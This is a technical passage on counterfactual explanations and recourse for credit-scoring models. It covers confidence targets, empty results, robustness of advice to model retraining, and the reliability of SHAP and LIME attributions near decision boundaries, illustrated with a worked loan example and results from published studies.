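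In *Prediction without Preclusion*, Kothari, Kulynych and colleagues (2023) found that between 0.2% and 31.3% of refused applicants in real credit data had no way to get approved, across three datasets and three types of model. They ran the model on every combination of feature values that each refused applicant could reach, imposing only constraints that apply to everyone, such as the fact that a longer account history also makes a person older. Someone who can't reach approval can't reach a higher target either, so a target of 0.9 would exclude at least as many people.

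The constraints on the search strongly affect how many applicants appear to have recourse. On one of the datasets, which covers home-equity credit and comes from the scoring company FICO, a logistic regression left 22.2% of refused applicants without recourse. When the search enforced only simple rules, such as whole numbers and features that can move in only one direction, about 1% appeared to lack it. A designer who leaves out constraints will see few empty results but will give some applicants advice they cannot follow.

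An empty result can also mean that the search failed. Kothari and colleagues tested DiCE, a popular program for generating counterfactuals, on applicants refused by an XGBoost model. On the FICO data, it found no counterfactual for 42.7% of them. Roughly half of these people had recourse that DiCE had missed, and the rest had none. The error message, "no counterfactuals found for the given configuration", was the same in both cases.

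Alibi, an open-source library of explanation methods, has default settings that make empty results more likely. According to Seldon's *CF*, the documentation page for its basic counterfactual method, the loss is similar to the one above, except that λ multiplies the distance. The software looks for the largest λ at which the result still satisfies

|f(x′) - target| ≤ tolerance.

The default target is 1.0 and the default tolerance is 0.05, so a counterfactual needs a confidence of at least 0.95. Alibi measures distance by adding up the absolute changes, so the smallest change for D is to raise income alone. Income would have to rise by 2.22 to reach 0.95, compared with 0.75 for approval. An applicant who could reach at most 0.94 would get no counterfactual, even though the bank approves at 0.5. Seldon notes that reducing the target could be useful.

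The search can also run out of steps. Seldon's reference page for the same method, *alibi.explainers.counterfactual*, gives default limits of 1,000 steps for each λ and 10 adjustments of λ. The software also moves on to another λ after 50 steps without a solution. The counterfactual in the result is initially "None", so a program that calls Alibi has to check for this value.

These limits matter most where the search has no slope to follow. A model built from decision trees has flat stretches, where small changes to a feature don't affect the confidence. Alibi always starts from the original case, and if that case is on a flat stretch, the search may use up its steps without making progress. Wachter and colleagues start from several random points, because a search can also settle on a solution that is better than those nearby but not the best overall.

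### When the tolerance band is too narrow

Suppose D's income can rise only in steps of 0.5, as it might under fixed pay grades. The possible confidences are then 0.378, 0.622, 0.818, 0.924 and 0.971. With a target of 0.7 and a tolerance of 0.05, the search fails because none of these is between 0.65 and 0.75, even though D could reach 0.818, which is above the target.

A band around τ excludes counterfactuals whose confidence is above the band, and few users would want to exclude them. Alibi's default target is 1, so this problem doesn't arise. But a user who lowers the target to 0.7 and leaves the tolerance at 0.05 will exclude everything above 0.75. To require a confidence of at least 0.7, the user can set the target to 0.85 and the tolerance to 0.15.

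The band causes few problems when confidence changes smoothly and features can take any value, because the smallest change that reaches τ then gives a confidence of exactly τ. It causes more when confidence changes in jumps, as with whole-number features, decision trees, or methods that choose from existing cases.

*Does Predictive Fairness Imply Recourse Fairness?* (2026) uses a simpler, one-sided requirement, in which the counterfactual's score only has to reach the decision threshold, and reports the margin above the threshold as a separate measure.

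### FACE: choosing a counterfactual from the data

FACE, the method of Poyiadzi and colleagues, doesn't invent a changed case. It picks one from the data and finds a route to it through other real cases. The user sets two thresholds for the destination: a minimum confidence, t_p, and a minimum density, t_d, which measures how common similar cases are. The method has three steps:

1. Link pairs of cases that are no more than a distance ε apart, provided a person could make the move between them. Each link has a cost, which is higher if the link is long or passes through an area with little data.
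2. Mark every case with a confidence of at least t_p and a density of at least t_d as a candidate.
3. Find the cheapest route along the links from the applicant to a candidate.

Suppose A, B and C are the only approved customers in the bank's data, and ignore density. With t_p = 0.9, A is the only candidate. D is 1.87 away from A and 1.17 away from B, while A and B are 0.88 apart. If ε is 1.0, D has no links, so the method returns nothing. If ε is 1.2, D can reach A through B, a path of total length 2.05. With t_p = 0.96, no value of ε would help, because nobody in the data has a confidence that high. An invented case could reach 0.96 with a change of 1.91.

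Choosing a counterfactual from the data can therefore also fail because there is no candidate or no route to one. It also tends to require a larger change. Even the direct distance to A is longer than the 1.51 that D needs for a confidence of 0.9. But it gives D a destination that somebody has occupied, and intermediate steps towards it.

Poyiadzi and colleagues show an empty result in their own toy example. In one version, which links each case to its nearest neighbours, they required a confidence of at least 0.75 throughout:

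| Neighbours | Distance limit ε | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 | no counterfactual |
| 4 | 0.35 | a "good" counterfactual |
| 10 | 0.80 | a "bad" counterfactual |

They present this as realistic use, in which someone starts with strict settings and relaxes them until a counterfactual appears. The confidence threshold stayed at 0.75, so the first search must have failed because of missing links. A user who responded to the empty result by lowering the threshold might have given up confidence unnecessarily. Allowing longer links is also risky, because they can cross the sparse areas that FACE is meant to avoid.

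The density threshold is needed because high confidence doesn't ensure that a case is realistic. *CONFEX* (2025) gives an example using conformal prediction, a technique that outputs a set of classes and guarantees how often the set contains the true one. A basic version of the method accepted a counterfactual only if this set contained a single class. This requirement pushed the counterfactual further past the boundary, as intended, but into an area with no data. The guarantee did not hold there, because it applies only to new cases that resemble the ones used for calibration. A lender who raises the target threshold without checking density could also get unrealistic counterfactuals.

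### TRUST: confidence as a constraint

*Target-confidence Recourse Using tSeTlin machines* (Abeyrathna, El Mekkaoui and colleagues, 2026) presents TRUST, a method that looks for the smallest change that satisfies |M(x′) - τ| ≤ ε, where M is the model's probability for the desired class, τ is the confidence the user asks for, and ε here is a tolerance. This constraint has the same form as Alibi's.

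Their classifier is a probabilistic Tsetlin machine, in which logical rules vote on the class. The conditions in each rule vary randomly between runs, and averaging over many runs gives the probability. The search uses Bayesian optimisation, which chooses each new trial based on the results of earlier ones.

The rules show why one counterfactual is more confident than another. In one example, counterfactuals were sought that would lead the model to predict survival beyond five years for a 56-year-old breast-cancer patient with nine positive lymph nodes. The counterfactual had four positive nodes at τ = 0.5 and two at τ = 0.85. Both satisfy a rule that requires at most four, but the limit has a probability of about 0.225 of tightening to three, which would rule out the counterfactual with four. These counterfactuals explain the model but do not offer recourse, since patients cannot choose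 to have fewer positive nodes.

Abeyrathna and colleagues tested TRUST on two synthetic datasets and two small real ones: Iris (flower measurements) and Haberman (survival records for 306 breast-cancer patients). They took 10 cases from each dataset, repeated each search 10 times and used a tolerance of 0.1. To measure stability, they added slight noise to 50 copies of each counterfactual and calculated the share that the model assigned to the desired class.

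| Dataset | τ = 0.5: distance | Confidence | Stable share | τ = 0.85: distance | Confidence | Stable share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic, 2 features | 0.304 | 0.452 | 0.347 | 0.372 | 0.805 | 1.000 |
| Synthetic, 5 features | 0.375 | 0.506 | 0.523 | 0.372 | 0.809 | 1.000 |
| Iris | 0.366 | 0.417 | 0.216 | 0.507 | 0.777 | 0.925 |
| Haberman | 0.277 | 0.883 | 1.000 | 0.099 | 0.917 | 1.000 |

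The comparison exaggerates the benefit of a higher target, which appears to make counterfactuals far more stable with only a modest drawback. With τ = 0.5, a tolerance of 0.1 accepts a confidence as low as 0.4. Average confidence was below 0.5 on Iris and on the first synthetic dataset, so some of the accepted cases had not changed class, although Abeyrathna and colleagues report that every query received a valid counterfactual. These cases can hardly be stable in a class they never reached, so including them lowers the measured stability at τ = 0.5.

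The Haberman results have a different problem, which is that the search evidently did not enforce its confidence constraint at τ = 0.5. The average confidence was 0.883, far outside the permitted range of 0.4 to 0.6, and the changes were nearly three times as large as those for the higher target. The paper's abstract uses this dataset, with its distance of 0.10 at a confidence of 0.92, as its example of recourse that requires only small changes.

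That leaves two datasets on which higher confidence clearly required larger changes, by 22% and 39%. Comparisons with older methods are also difficult to interpret, because those methods explained a neural network and TRUST explained a Tsetlin machine. Abeyrathna and colleagues acknowledge that they used few datasets and few target levels, and that the approach depends on meaningful probabilities. The trade-off follows from the mathematics of models like the bank's, but 40 cases are weak evidence of its size in practice.

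### Whether TRUST was first

FACE, an earlier method, lets the user set a minimum confidence for the counterfactual, and its published example uses 0.75. Abeyrathna and colleagues nevertheless list FACE among methods that require only a change of class, and they describe their own formulation as the first in which the user sets confidence as a constraint on the counterfactual.

In *A General Search-based Framework for Generating Textual Counterfactual Explanations*, Gilo and Markovitch (2024) define a counterfactual as a text that the classifier assigns to the desired class with confidence above a user-chosen threshold τ, and they look for the nearest one. In one example, their program turns a positive film review into a negative one by changing "never dull" to "never entertaining". The threshold is only a minimum, so a text is never rejected because the classifier is too confident. Their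 standard setting is τ = 0.5, which, with two classes, requires nothing beyond a change of class, so the experiments provide little evidence about higher thresholds.

*QUCE* (Duell, Seisenberger and colleagues, 2024) also accepts a counterfactual only if its probability for the desired class reaches a threshold. Its search also penalizes cases that don't resemble the training data. QUCE and Alibi's constraint both precede TRUST, so TRUST's claim to be first is wrong. TRUST's more original contribution is using rules to explain why two counterfactuals differ in confidence.

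### What to offer when the target is out of reach

*Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) describes a property called Success, which a counterfactual method has if it returns at least one explanation for every query. A method with a fixed target threshold lacks this property if it may be unable to reach the threshold for some queries. Gilo and Markovitch's method comes close to Success because it starts with the nearest training text that qualifies and replaces it only if the search finds something closer. It returns nothing only if no training text qualifies.

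Returning nothing makes sense if a counterfactual below the target would be useless or dangerous. It makes less sense for D, who can raise only income, and by at most 1.0. That increase would get D approved under the current model with a confidence of 0.62, but D wouldn't learn this if the method returned nothing. Although 0.62 is below the bank's target of 0.9, the bank approves loans at 0.5 and approved B at 0.731.

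The bank could instead offer the best available option and state that it falls short of the target. That option must still reach 0.5, because a change that doesn't is not a counterfactual. If D could raise income by at most 0.5, confidence would reach only 0.378, and D would make the effort and be refused again. In that case, the bank should tell D that no permitted rise in income would lead to approval.

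Software should give that message only if it has proved it true. Kothari and colleagues distinguish between finding an action, proving that none exists, and abstaining. Their proofs cover only features with a limited set of possible values. For continuous features, they suggest that sampling could give a probabilistic answer. For a simple model like the bank's, the software can calculate the highest reachable confidence before searching.

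A third possibility is to show several counterfactuals. Wachter and colleagues recommend this because a single one may depend on something the person can't change. Similarly, if D can change all three features, the bank could show the changes needed to reach confidences of 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 side by side. This seems the best choice for a lender, because D knows better than the bank how hard each change would be and how much a safety margin is worth.

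The bank would have to explain the numbers, though. A confidence of 0.7 is the model's estimate of the chance that someone in D's new position would repay. D could easily read it as a 70% chance of approval, when approval is certain under the current model at any confidence of 0.5 or more.

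## Whether high-confidence counterfactuals survive retraining

A counterfactual is computed from one version of a model, but the bank will judge a returning applicant with the version in use at that time. Suppose the bank tells applicant D to raise income from -0.5 to 0.25, which brings the confidence in approval to exactly 0.5. Before D reapplies, the bank retrains its model and the weight on income falls from 2 to 1.9. With an income of 0.25, D's score S is now -0.025 and the confidence is 0.494, so the bank refuses D again. If D had instead raised income to 0.94, for a confidence of 0.8 under the old model, the new model would have given 0.78 and the bank would have approved the loan.

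Retraining a model on almost the same data can invalidate many counterfactuals. In *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Tree-Based Ensembles*, Dutta, Long and colleagues (2022) removed a single record from German Credit, a dataset of 1,000 borrowers, and retrained an XGBoost model. About 27% of the closest counterfactuals were no longer valid, meaning the new model did not give them the desired class.

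No counterfactual can survive every change to the model. Dutta and colleagues prove that for any tree ensemble, there is another ensemble under which all of the first one's counterfactuals fail. Every guarantee therefore covers only some changes, and a lender has to check whether its own updates are among them.

### Retraining a forest on the same data

A random forest is a collection of decision trees, each trained on a random resample of the data. The forest's score for a class is the share of trees that vote for it. Two forests trained on identical data differ by chance alone, and Forel, Parmentier and Vidal (2022), in *Don't Explain Noise*, measured how many counterfactuals this invalidates. For each of eight datasets, they trained a forest of 100 trees, found the closest counterfactual for each of five cases, and then trained a second forest on the same data. They did this 40 times,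 and later ran a smaller version of the experiment with 400 trees.

| Dataset | Features | Still valid, 100 trees | Still valid, 400 trees |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 5 | 92% | 92% |
| Phishing | 30 | 80% | 89% |
| Adult | 11 | 62% | 59% |
| Students Performance | 30 | 39% | 53% |
| German Credit | 9 | 35% | 47% |
| Online News | 47 | 32% | 49% |
| Credit Card Default | 14 | 27% | 39% |
| Spambase | 57 | 17% | 24% |

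With 100 trees, fewer than half of the counterfactuals survived on five of the eight datasets. COMPAS did well, probably because it has few features and they take only whole-number values, so the smallest possible change often goes well past the decision boundary.

### A score threshold for 100 trees

Forel and colleagues start from the probability p that a newly trained tree votes to approve a given counterfactual. If the trees are independent, and all trained in the same way on the same data, the number of approving votes in a new forest follows a binomial distribution. For 100 trees, the chance that a new forest lacks a majority for approval is

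P(votes ≤ 50) = Σ C(100, k)·p^k·(1 - p)^(100 - k), for k from 0 to 50.

| Chance p that one tree approves | No majority (50 votes or fewer) | Fewer than half (49 votes or fewer) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 46% | 38% |
| 0.55 | 18% | 13% |
| 0.60 | 3% | 2% |

The columns differ in how they treat a tie. Forel and colleagues count a 50-50 vote as approval but base their threshold on the chance of 50 votes or fewer, which makes the threshold conservative.

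To set the threshold, the designer chooses an acceptable chance of failure, α, and finds the p that gives it. For 100 trees, p must be about 0.57 for a 10% chance of failure, 0.59 for 5% and 0.62 for 1%. For 400 trees, about 0.53 is enough for 10%, because the result of a larger vote varies less. The software then searches for the closest input whose vote share in the existing forest reaches this level. This target threshold is like those in the previous section, except that it is calculated from a required probability of remaining valid. Any counterfactual search can use it without training more trees.

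These numbers apply only to vote shares. A vote share of 0.6 means that 60 of the 100 trees vote to approve, not that 60% of such applicants repay. The derivation also assumes that the trees are independent, so it fails for boosting methods such as XGBoost, which train each tree to correct the ones before it.

### Why the vote share only estimates p

Nobody knows p for a particular counterfactual. The existing forest is a sample of 100 trees, and if p is 0.55, the vote share in such a sample has a standard deviation of about 0.05. Even a counterfactual with a p of 0.51 will get 60 or more votes about 4% of the time.

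The search makes this error worse because it selects inputs that happened to get unusually many votes from the existing forest. Suppose there are 20 equally close inputs, each with a p of 0.45, and assume their votes are independent. Each has an 18% chance of getting at least 50 votes, so there is a 98% chance that at least one does. The search will nearly always find a "counterfactual", but a new forest will classify it as one only 18% of the time. This would explain why measured validity can be far below the 50% or so that the binomial argument predicts for a counterfactual exactly on the boundary. Forel and colleagues call such counterfactuals noise because they result from chance in training and explain nothing about the data.

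They tested the threshold with and without a margin for error in the vote share. A margin based on a 95% confidence interval would raise the 0.57 above to about 0.67. The plain threshold achieved the required validity on every dataset except Spambase, which needed the margin. When they trained the first forest on 80% of the data and the second on all of it, the plain threshold was enough on five datasets, and the other three needed the margin. They suggest an α of 0.2 as a reasonable compromise between validity and distance.

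When no permitted change reaches the threshold, the program relaxes it at a heavy penalty and still returns a counterfactual. A lender would therefore have to check the vote share before promising anything.

The formal guarantees are much narrower than the experiments. They cover ensembles of "convex" learners, such as trees with one split, whereas the forests in the experiments had trees up to four levels deep. For a forest of fixed size, the guarantee also requires every tree to assign the counterfactual to the desired class. With three continuous features and an α of 0.1, it takes 205 unanimous trees to be 95% sure that the counterfactual is robust. With Spambase's 57 features, it takes about 2,800.

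### When confidence at one point misleads

Most classifiers have no independent votes to count, so other methods use the confidence scores of inputs near the counterfactual. Dutta and colleagues point out that a tree ensemble can give one input a high score and its close neighbours low ones. A small change in the model could then give that input a low score too.

Dutta and colleagues' measure, counterfactual stability, samples many points around the counterfactual and takes the model's average confidence at those points minus the standard deviation. The table compares two invented counterfactuals, with five sampled points each instead of the 1,000 that Dutta and colleagues use.

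| Confidence at the point | Confidence at five neighbours | Average | Standard deviation | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.78, 0.79, 0.80, 0.81, 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.01 | 0.79 |
| 0.90 | 0.90, 0.90, 0.90, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.66 | 0.29 | 0.37 |

A target threshold of 0.85 would accept only the counterfactual in the uneven region, while a stability threshold of 0.7 would accept only the other one.

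RobX starts with a counterfactual from any other method. If the counterfactual's stability is below a threshold, RobX moves it step by step towards nearby training cases that meet the threshold, and stops when the counterfactual meets it too.

In the bank's loan model, stability adds nothing to confidence because the score S is equally steep everywhere. Every input with a confidence of 0.80 has a stability of about 0.76, so a stability threshold is just a higher target threshold. The difference between stability and confidence matters for trees and neural networks. Abeyrathna and colleagues describe the counterfactuals that TRUST finds at a high target confidence as robust "by construction", but high confidence at one point does not ensure robustness where the score is uneven. They did not retrain the model to check.

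### What the probabilistic guarantees assume

Dutta and colleagues prove that if a training case has a stability of at least τ, where τ is above 0.5, the chance that the new model rejects it is at most

V²/(V² + (τ - 0.5)²).

Here V is the largest standard deviation, across retrainings, of the new model's confidence in a training case. If V is 0.1, the bound is 20% for a τ of 0.7 and 10% for 0.8. The proof assumes that the new model's average confidence in the case is above the case's stability, and that V is small for inputs in the data. The theorem does not cover points between real cases, where RobX often stops.

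The assumption about V is also questionable. Forel and colleagues tested two methods that keep counterfactuals close to the training data, and neither made the counterfactuals reliably robust.

Hamman, Noorani and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Counterfactual Explanations for Neural Networks With Probabilistic Guarantees*, replace the standard deviation with a penalty for distance:

R = average of [m(x_i) - γ·distance(x, x_i)] over k sampled neighbours x_i.

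Here m is the current model, and γ is the fastest that any updated model's confidence can change per unit of distance. The new model's confidence at x therefore cannot be lower than its confidence at a neighbour minus γ times the distance. If the old and new models also agree closely on average across the neighbours, the new confidence at x must be close to R or above it. The theorem states that it is at least R - ε with a probability of at least

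1 - exp(-kε²/(8(γ_m + γ)²σ²)),

where γ_m is the current model's own limit on steepness and σ is the spread of the neighbours. A counterfactual is very likely to stay valid if R - ε is at least 0.5.

For the loan model, with 1,000 neighbours, a σ of 0.1 and an ε of 0.05, the formula gives a failure probability of less than one in a billion. This looks too low, because the theorem applies only if ε is more than twice the amount by which any updated model's average confidence around x can differ from the current model's. If retraining could lower that average by 0.1, ε would have to exceed 0.2 and R would have to exceed 0.7. Sampling more neighbours lowers the stated failure probability but gives no information about how much retraining will change the model.

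The theorem also assumes that, averaged over possible retrainings, every input keeps its current confidence. γ is usually unknown, so in practice Hamman and colleagues use the difference in confidence between x and each neighbour instead. They acknowledge that this version lacks the same guarantee.

### Stability compared with a higher target

A designer could skip the stability test and set a higher target threshold, which Dutta and colleagues tried on FICO's home-equity credit data. They trained a model on half of the training data, generated counterfactuals, and retrained on the other half. In the table, typicality is an outlier score averaged over the counterfactuals. It ranges from +1 if all of them resemble real cases to -1 if none do.

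| Requirement | Distance | Still valid | Typicality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence above 0.5 | 0.21 | 29.5% | 0.36 |
| Confidence above 0.7 | 0.59 | 92.2% | -0.01 |
| Confidence above 0.75 | 1.13 | 98.9% | -0.32 |
| Confidence above 0.8 | 2.11 | 100% | -0.70 |
| Confidence above 0.5, then RobX | 1.52 | 100% | 0.91 |

Raising the target confidence from 0.5 to 0.7 more than tripled the share of counterfactuals that survived retraining, with less than half the distance that RobX needed. However, Dutta and colleagues advise against using a higher target by itself because the counterfactuals looked less and less like real borrowers, and the search became slower and sometimes found nothing. The right target also varies. On German Credit, only 83.9% of counterfactuals stayed valid at a target of 0.8, and 97.7% did at 0.99.

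Hamman and colleagues compared thresholds on confidence and on their practical stability measure, also on German Credit. At a threshold of 0.9, 71% of counterfactuals survived with confidence alone and 89% with stability, but the stable ones were further away. Matching the results by distance gives a different picture:

| Confidence alone: distance | Still valid | Stability: distance | Still valid |
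|---|---|---|---|
| 0.63 | 42.8% | 0.65 | 52.0% |
| 0.68 | 61.0% | 0.68 | 61.7% |
| 0.76 | 71.0% | 0.76 | 67.0% |

With distance measured as the sum of the changes to each feature, confidence alone kept 79.5% of counterfactuals valid after retraining at a distance of 2.24, and stability kept 72.9% valid at 2.40. So on this dataset, much of the apparent benefit of stability came from larger changes, which a higher target threshold would also have produced.

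### Results from 2025 and 2026

Researchers had mostly tested each method against the kind of model change it was designed for. In *Robust to Which Model Change?*, Kostrzewa and Zięba (2026) tested eight methods against the same eight kinds of change, including new random starting weights, resampled data, altered labels and different network sizes. They used neural networks on four datasets and made 200 changed versions of each network.

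Their main finding is that a guarantee against small shifts in a network's parameters may offer little protection against retraining. Such shifts changed 0.95% of predictions on average, while retraining on resampled data changed 4.9%. The clearest failure was APΔS, which Marzari, Leofante and colleagues introduced in *Rigorous Probabilistic Guarantees for Robust Counterfactual Explanations* (2024). They had proved that computing robustness to parameter shifts exactly is NP-complete, which makes it impractical for large networks, so APΔS samples possible shifts and gives a probabilistic guarantee. On breast-cancer data, 94% of its counterfactuals survived small parameter shifts, but only 11% survived retraining from new starting weights.

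The table shows results for the home-equity data, averaged over all eight kinds of change. Its distances are not comparable with those in the earlier tables.

| Method | Distance | Still valid |
|---|---|---|
| APΔS | 0.363 | 94.7% |
| Wachter and colleagues' basic search | 0.435 | 52.1% |
| Nearest approved training case | 0.858 | 83.1% |
| BetaRCE | 0.920 | 97.8% |
| RobX, moderate threshold | 0.959 | 100% |
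| RobX, strict threshold | 1.367 | 100% |

RobX was the most consistent method, with at least 99.4% of its counterfactuals surviving each kind of change on each dataset. Its stricter threshold moved counterfactuals farther from the original inputs here without improving validity. BetaRCE, from 2025, trains 32 models on resampled data and accepts a counterfactual if, with 95% confidence, at least 90% of such models would classify it as approved. It resembles Forel and colleagues' approach but works for any classifier the lender can retrain.

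APΔS did surprisingly well on this dataset, with the shortest distance of all. The contrast with the breast-cancer data is probably because APΔS was set to tolerate parameter shifts about six times larger here. When Kostrzewa and Zięba based this setting on the much larger differences between fully retrained networks, APΔS found no counterfactual in any of 30 trial searches.

The good results for RobX conflict with those of Forel and colleagues, who found that it was not robust on Spambase. They tried stability thresholds only up to 0.7, while Kostrzewa and Zięba based theirs on the training cases and got values from 0.74 to 1.00. The results may also differ because one study used forests and the other used neural networks.

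Kostrzewa, Zięba and Stefanowski (2026), in *A Probabilistic Consensus-Driven Approach for Robust Counterfactual Explanations*, train 40 models on resampled data and let the user set a minimum for their average confidence. They describe this minimum as the share of models that must agree, but average confidence can differ from that share. If all 40 models predict approval with a confidence of 0.6, they agree but still fail a threshold of 0.8. The method steers the search towards inputs that meet the minimum, but does not formally guarantee that the result is valid.

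Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, require a high average confidence across plausible models and also a low variance. They prove that if the average is at least 1 - δ, then after an update it is at least

(1 - δ) - 2·√(KL/2),

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the update moves the probability distribution over the model's parameters. Starting from 0.95, the bound stays above 0.5 as long as KL is below about 0.10. In their worked example, each update added 1% of the data and KL was never above 0.0005, so the example is a mild test. A bank cannot know KL until it has retrained, so the bound does not tell D in advance whether the advice will hold.

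For linear models like the bank's, *Optimal Robust Recourse with L^p-Bounded Model Change* (2025) gives an exact algorithm for finding the recourse that takes the least effort while remaining valid under every change to the weights up to a set size. Earlier work let every weight shift by the maximum amount at once, which can make robust recourse very hard to carry out. Limiting the overall change excludes some of these worst cases and so may allow recourse that takes less effort.

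### Changes that the guarantees leave out

Most of these guarantees assume that future data will resemble past data. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) describes exceptions that cover a range of plausible future populations, but the designer still has to specify the range. Recourse can fail even if the model never changes. In *Time Can Invalidate Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), De Toni, Teso and colleagues kept the classifier fixed and simulated people whose circumstances followed a trend. Robust methods failed more often as the trend grew stronger. If D's debt rises from 0.3 to 0.4 while D is working towards an income of 0.25, the confidence is 0.475 and the bank refuses the loan.

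A bank can also change its approval policy. Kostrzewa and Zięba keep the approval threshold at 0.5, and the forest calculation assumes a simple majority. If the bank began to require 60 of the 100 votes, a counterfactual with a p of 0.60 would fail about 46% of the time instead of 3%. A higher target gives some protection against a stricter policy, but none of these guarantees accounts for the chance that the bank will adopt one.

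The bank could instead promise to honour its advice for a fixed period. Dutta and colleagues object that this would require a lot of storage and would be unfair to a near-identical applicant who never received the advice. Storage seems a minor problem for a bank that keeps loan applications anyway. The unfairness is real, but D acted on what the bank said, which gives D a claim that the other applicant lacks.

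Honouring the advice is riskier for the bank if following it raises D's score without making D more likely to repay. *Performative Validity of Recourse Explanations* (König, Fokkema et al., 2025) gives the example of a job applicant who could earn a master's degree or update code on GitHub more often. Either might change the model's decision, but software can generate the GitHub updates automatically. If many applicants do this, the employer's next model will learn that GitHub activity no longer indicates skill, and the advice will stop working. Raising the target threshold doesn't prevent this, because applicants can reach it with more fake updates.

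König and colleagues recommend advising people to change only factors that cause the real outcome. Their preferred version still sets a target threshold, but for the probability that the person will actually be qualified after making the change. Estimating that probability requires causal knowledge, which a classifier's confidence does not provide.

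## Why an uncertain prediction may have an unreliable attribution

SHAP and LIME return scores at any confidence, so a bank that adds an input threshold to them needs a reason to think that the explanations below it are worse. The usual argument has four steps:

1. Low confidence means that a case is close to the decision boundary or that the model had little relevant data.
2. Close to the boundary, a small change to the input flips the predicted class, so the explanation changes too.
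3. Where data are sparse, the model has to extrapolate, and an attribution describes an arbitrary extrapolation.
4. Explanations of low-confidence predictions are therefore unreliable, and users are better off without them.

### What low confidence indicates

A two-class model has low confidence exactly when its score is close to the boundary, regardless of how much data it has on similar cases. For example, the bank's model is slightly more confident about C than about B, although the bank has records of almost nobody like C.

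Sparse data can lower confidence if the bank averages several models. Suppose the bank also trains a stricter model, which subtracts 2 from S when income and debt are both above 1 and otherwise matches the original. Almost no past customers had both above 1, so the bank cannot tell from its records which model is right. The stricter model gives C a score of -0.8, so it refuses C with a confidence of 0.690. Averaged over the two models, the confidence in approving C is 0.539, while both models approve B with a confidence of 0.731. An input threshold of 0.6 would flag C if the bank applied it to the average, but not if the bank applied it to either model alone.

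### Attributions near the boundary

Whether an explanation changes abruptly at the boundary depends on which class the software explains. Take an applicant with an income of 0.5, an average credit history and a debt of 1, whose score is exactly 0. The bank approves the loan, but would refuse it if income were 0.05 lower. If the software always explains approval, that drop changes income's contribution from +1.0 to +0.9 and leaves debt's at -1.0. But if the software explains whichever class the model predicts, it switches from explaining approval to explaining refusal, so income's contribution goes from +1.0 to -0.9 and debt's from -1.0 to +1.0.

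The stability measure that Zhu and colleagues use shows the size of the difference. It comes from *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (2018) and is

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) - φ(x′)‖ / ‖x - x′‖ over all x′ within a distance ε of x,

where φ is the list of attributions. A high L means an unstable explanation. In practice, Zhu and colleagues set ε at 0.1 and try 30 nearby points. For the applicant above, the drop in income gives a ratio of 2 if the software always explains approval and about 55 if it explains the predicted class. Yet the facts are the same in both versions: income counts for the applicant, debt counts against, and the two nearly cancel out. The bank can avoid the jump by always explaining the approval score.

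Low confidence alone does not make an attribution unstable. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), which introduced SHAP, gives a formula for linear models that depends on the weights and feature values but not on confidence. With the class fixed, the loan model's L is therefore 2 at every confidence.

Attributions can also be less stable near the boundary if SHAP explains the confidence instead of S. The attributions then add up to the difference between the applicant's confidence and the average confidence. Lowering income by 0.1 reduces confidence by 0.050 for the applicant on the boundary but only 0.010 for A, so their sum changes about five times as much for the applicant on the boundary. This instability comes from the sigmoid function, which is steepest where the confidence is 0.5, and it disappears if the bank explains S.

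Score attributions are unstable when the model's behaviour changes sharply from one input to the next. In *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, LIME and SHAP were stable for a linear classifier but varied considerably between neighbouring inputs for a small neural network. *Analyzing Explainer Robustness via Probabilistic Lipschitzness of Prediction Functions* (2022) proves a lower bound, which depends on the model's smoothness, on how similar the explanations of nearby inputs will be. If a complex model is least smooth where the classes meet, its low-confidence predictions will often have unstable explanations, but that depends on the model.

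In *Boundary-Aware Uncertainty for Feature Attribution Explainers*, Hill, Masoomi and colleagues (2024) tried to measure the shape of the decision boundary directly. In their example, two patients have similar cholesterol and sodium intake and the same diagnosis, but cholesterol is the top feature for one and sodium for the other because the boundary near them is jagged. Their method samples points on the boundary and compares the distance between them along the boundary with the straight-line distance. The more the boundary bends, the less one case's explanation indicates about its neighbour's, so the method gives the explanation a higher uncertainty. It also gives higher uncertainty to explanations of cases farther from the training data.

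By this measure, being close to a straight boundary like the loan model's does not make an explanation more uncertain. When Hill and colleagues forced the model to be simpler, the average uncertainty on German Credit fell from 2.665 to 0.250. This drop confirms that the measure responds to complexity, but it does not show whether the flagged explanations were wrong.

### Attributions where data are sparse

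SHAP also explains C differently under the original loan model and the stricter one. If SHAP replaces missing features with their averages, C's attributions under the original model are +2.4 for income and -1.2 for debt. Under the stricter model, they are +1.4 and -2.2, because SHAP splits the penalty of 2 equally between the two features. C's most important feature therefore changes from income to debt.

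Each attribution correctly describes its own model, but which model the bank ended up with is arbitrary. In *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!*, Freiesleben and König (2023) note that models trained on the same data, with similar test results, disagree in regions without data. They accept that explanations from such regions can help with debugging, but argue that for most purposes people want to know how a model behaves where its training data supports its predictions. An auditor checking how the bank's software treats people like C should therefore see the attribution, but C should not take it as evidence about what makes borrowers default.

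Extrapolation also affects the explanations of ordinary cases, because SHAP and LIME run the model on altered inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls a model's behaviour on unrealistic inputs "extrapolation, not interpretation". Suppose customers with incomes above A's nearly always have little debt. LIME's altered copies of A's application could still include some with a high income and heavy debt, which is where the two models disagree. Both models are confident about A and agree with each other, so no input threshold would detect this problem. Restricting the alterations to realistic inputs would help, but it requires another model to identify those inputs, and someone has to validate that model too.

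### Using two kinds of uncertainty

Zhu and colleagues replace the single confidence threshold with two tests. If epistemic uncertainty is high, the system withholds the explanation. Otherwise, it shows a counterfactual when aleatoric uncertainty is high and an attribution when it is low. They reason that where classes overlap, an attribution may need many features and change easily, while a case from the other class is probably nearby. A short, stable attribution is more likely where the classes are well separated.

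One of their methods estimates the two uncertainties from entropy, which for two classes runs from 0 for a certain prediction to 1 for an even split. Aleatoric uncertainty is the average entropy of several models' predictions. Total uncertainty is the entropy of the models' average prediction, and epistemic uncertainty is the total minus the aleatoric part. The table shows this method applied to the two loan models, with invented cut-offs of 0.1 for epistemic and 0.5 for aleatoric uncertainty.

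| Applicant | Aleatoric | Epistemic | What the system shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.28 | 0 | attribution |
| B | 0.84 | 0 | counterfactual |
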